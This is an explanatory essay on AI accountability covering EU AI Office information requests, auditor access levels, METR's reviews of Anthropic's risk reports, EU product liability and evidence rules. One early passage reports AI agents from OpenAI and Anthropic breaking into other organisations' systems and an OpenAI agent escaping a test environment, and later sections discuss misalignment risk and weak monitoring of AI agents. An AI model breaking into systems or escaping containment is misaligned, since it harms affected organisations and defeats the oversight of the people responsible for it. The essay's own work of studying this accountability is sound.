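The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went out on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build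 on someone else's model, so the bank's software supplier could report a developer that withholds information.

The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act regulates models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment.

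The Commission could go further and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, its spokesman said on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it did not appear to have fined anyone or used Article 92. It may have plenty of time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure under which any of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limitation period, up to a total of ten years. To protect confidential evidence, the draft would also let companies under investigation see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

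### What can an auditor learn from each kind of access?

The powers to demand documents, code and access are useful only if they match what an investigator needs to find out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access also covers the weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built and uses the system, such as its documents, training data and internal test results.

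| Access | What an auditor of the credit model could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often it refuses sound applicants, and whether changing a postcode changes the result | Whether it has rare faults, and whether customers get the same model |
| Weights and internal activity | Which version gave a past answer, and what happens when a feature is suppressed | Who knew about a fault, and how the bank used the score |
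| Documents and staff | Which tests the company ran, what it found and who approved the release | Whether the documents are complete and the staff candid |

Queries are enough to measure common errors. If an auditor runs 3,000 randomly chosen files and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such files is below about 0.1%. But if the model always fails on a combination of facts that occurs in one file in 20,000, the chance that her sample contains such a file is only about 14%. With the weights, she can calculate how the output would respond to small changes in many inputs at once, and use this to search for failures. She can also train a copy of the model a little further, which sometimes brings out abilities that it doesn't show in response to queries.

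METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could learn only so much from querying Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR (2026) ran the model through an interface on 38 of its own hardest software tasks, but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that conclusion relied partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

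Developers often object that outsiders with access to the weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could test a model without taking a copy away. They could use an interface that never reveals the weights, or work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors often do.

Later proposals focus on how much confidence an audit justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that this discussion is premature, because AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. An accountant can check a balance sheet because accounting rules define what counts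 as an asset, but no comparable rules define a "low" risk of losing control of a model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risks from its models and has let METR review several of them. These reviews show how much an outsider's conclusions can depend on what the company shares.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

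Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. The previous report had rated it "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document. The public version of the August report left out specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

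In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in October. They could read only the internal version of the report, so they could not check it against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could therefore have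 reached the same verdict as METR while trusting the safeguards too much. That mistake would matter more for the next model, because limited capability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve.

Anthropic then gave METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and the company couldn't veto what they published about risk (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). It kept the right to redact non-public information. In November, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and point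 out where redactions had affected them.

One gap between the public and private evidence has become public. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help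 other labs to go faster.

Redactions are not always this extensive. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of the redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted.

In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and judge its answers. The only consequence it can impose is bad publicity, and it has access because Anthropic agreed to provide it. The AI Office can demand evidence without a company's consent, but it may have fewer people who know what to ask for. It would probably learn most by hiring evaluators like METR under Article 92, which would give them access that a company couldn't withdraw after an unfavourable review.

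### When the defendant holds the evidence

Regulators' powers don't compensate injured people, who normally have to sue and prove their case, often with evidence the other side holds. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this easier for some victims. It replaces 1985 rules that, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, aimed at a fair balance between consumers and producers.

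The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. This was disputed under the old rules. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was not careless. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

Suppose a diabetic patient follows an app that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. It recommends far too much, and she has a seizure. Her claim might go like this:

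1. She shows that it is plausible, for example with medical records and a screenshot of the recommended dose.
2. The court orders the app's maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can order the maker to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand.
3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. The patient must still prove that the defect caused her seizure, but the court presumes this too if a seizure is the kind of harm that such a defect typically causes.
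4. If the maker complies and the evidence is still too complex for her to prove her case, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. She only has to show that they are likely.
5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

The fourth step comes closest to making explanation unnecessary. According to the directive's introduction, a patient who sues over an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works, or why that makes her case hard to prove. If the maker can't find an explanation, it has to pay.

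How much the presumption helps depends on the country. Suppose experts put the chance that the app caused the seizure at 61%. In Ireland, where a fact is proven if it is more likely than not, the patient might win without the presumption. German judges must normally be convinced of a fact, so the same evidence would usually fail on its own, but it might make the link "likely" enough for the presumption to apply. At 35%, the presumption would probably not help her in either country. The EU Court of Justice has not yet interpreted "likely".

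A maker that kept no logs could be better off than one that hides them, because the disclosure duty covers only existing evidence. The directive partly deals with this by presuming a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. Its introduction mentions products that lack logging functions required by law. But the AI Act's logging rules won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so until then the patient may have to rely on the fourth step.

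The maker also has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer can't use this defence merely because it didn't understand its own model. But if nobody could have found the fault, the patient bears the loss, except in countries that exclude the defence.

From 9 December 2026, member states must apply the directive to products that go on the market after that date. It is unclear how many of the 27 will be ready. If a country is late, claimants there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

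### The applicant's claim against the bank

None of this helps the loan applicant, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses or discrimination.

A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

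She may do better with older laws. Under the GDPR, a person harmed by a breach can claim compensation, and the company escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. The bank must also keep its data accurate and be able to show that it has done so. By the same reasoning, it should have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the stranger's missed payment out of the applicant's file. She would still have to prove her loss and what caused it.

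As early as 1989, the Court shifted the burden of proof because a decision process was opaque. The Danish company Danfoss paid individual supplements that its employees could not understand, and women earned less on average than men. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency and women in a relatively large group earn less on average than men, the employer has to prove that it is not discriminating. EU law now has a similar rule for race discrimination in services, including loans. If the bank's model refused one ethnic group more often, the bank could therefore have to justify its decisions even if nobody had examined the model. But to get that far, the applicant would need figures for many other customers, which the bank holds.

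### Rule 707

American law mostly leaves these problems to the rules of evidence. A party that calls an expert witness in federal court must show that the expert used sufficient data and reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably. A party that submits a computer's conclusion without an expert might avoid this test. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the test to those conclusions too, except for the output of simple scientific instruments.

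Suppose a company sues a supplier and submits an AI system's estimate of its lost profits. Under the proposed rule, the company would have to show that the estimate was more likely than not reliable. If the system's developer refused to reveal how the system worked or how often it was wrong, the judge could exclude the estimate, so the missing information would hurt the party that chose to rely on the system. Under the English presumption, by contrast, missing information hurt Horizon's victims, against whom the system's output was used.

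The rule would cover only evidence in court, so it would not govern the bank's decision to refuse a loan. Some critics also feared that it would encourage parties to submit AI output without an expert who could be cross-examined. The proposal's prospects got worse after the advisory committee declined to recommend it in 2026. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. The obstacles included the burden on litigators and disagreement about how to define AI.

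### Should providers explain, or pay?

Lawmakers who want to help people like the patient and the applicant have two main options. They can require providers to make their outputs auditable, or let providers build what they like and make them bear the loss when they can't explain what happened.

The best argument for auditing is that it doesn't depend on victims complaining. A supervisor who tests a credit model on 10,000 files can discover that it rejects too many people from one district before any of them complains. Most would never complain, because each sees only her own rejection. Auditing is also better when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay in damages, as with the catastrophic risks that METR reviews.

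An audit requirement must define what counts as auditable. If it requires a true explanation of every output, it bans large language models from the uses it covers, since nobody can provide one. If documents and average error rates are enough, a provider may satisfy the inspector and still be unable to tell a patient why she got the wrong dose. Every provider also has to pay for compliance, including those whose systems harm nobody.

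If providers must compensate victims even when an output remains unexplained, no one has to define a good explanation. Each provider knows its own system best, so it can choose the cheapest way to protect itself. One might keep detailed logs, another might switch to a simpler model, and a third might decide that occasional compensation costs less than either.

This works only if enough victims claim and win. The wrongful refusals in the earlier example cost the bank's sound applicants an average of $60 each, and a second look that would prevent them cost $15 a file. The bank would pay for the second look if every victim claimed and won, but if only one in 20 did, it would expect to pay $3 per sound applicant and would save money by letting the mistakes happen. The second look pays for itself only if at least a quarter of the victims succeed.

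A presumption can also make companies pay for harm they didn't cause. Suppose 100 people sue over outputs that nobody can now check, and the model was at fault in 40 cases. If the claimants bear the burden of proof, they all lose, and the courts get 40 cases wrong. If the provider automatically loses, the courts get 60 wrong. The Product Liability Directive's requirement that a defect or causal link be likely is therefore sensible. Some lawmakers might still prefer the 60 errors to the 40, because the provider could have kept records and can spread the cost over all its customers, while the claimants could do neither.

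Compensation seems the better tool for serious injuries to identifiable people, who have a reason to sue. Auditing suits discrimination, disasters too large to compensate, and small losses spread over many people. Even a system that relies mainly on compensation needs a basic duty to keep logs, because a provider can otherwise weaken the case against it by recording as little as possible.
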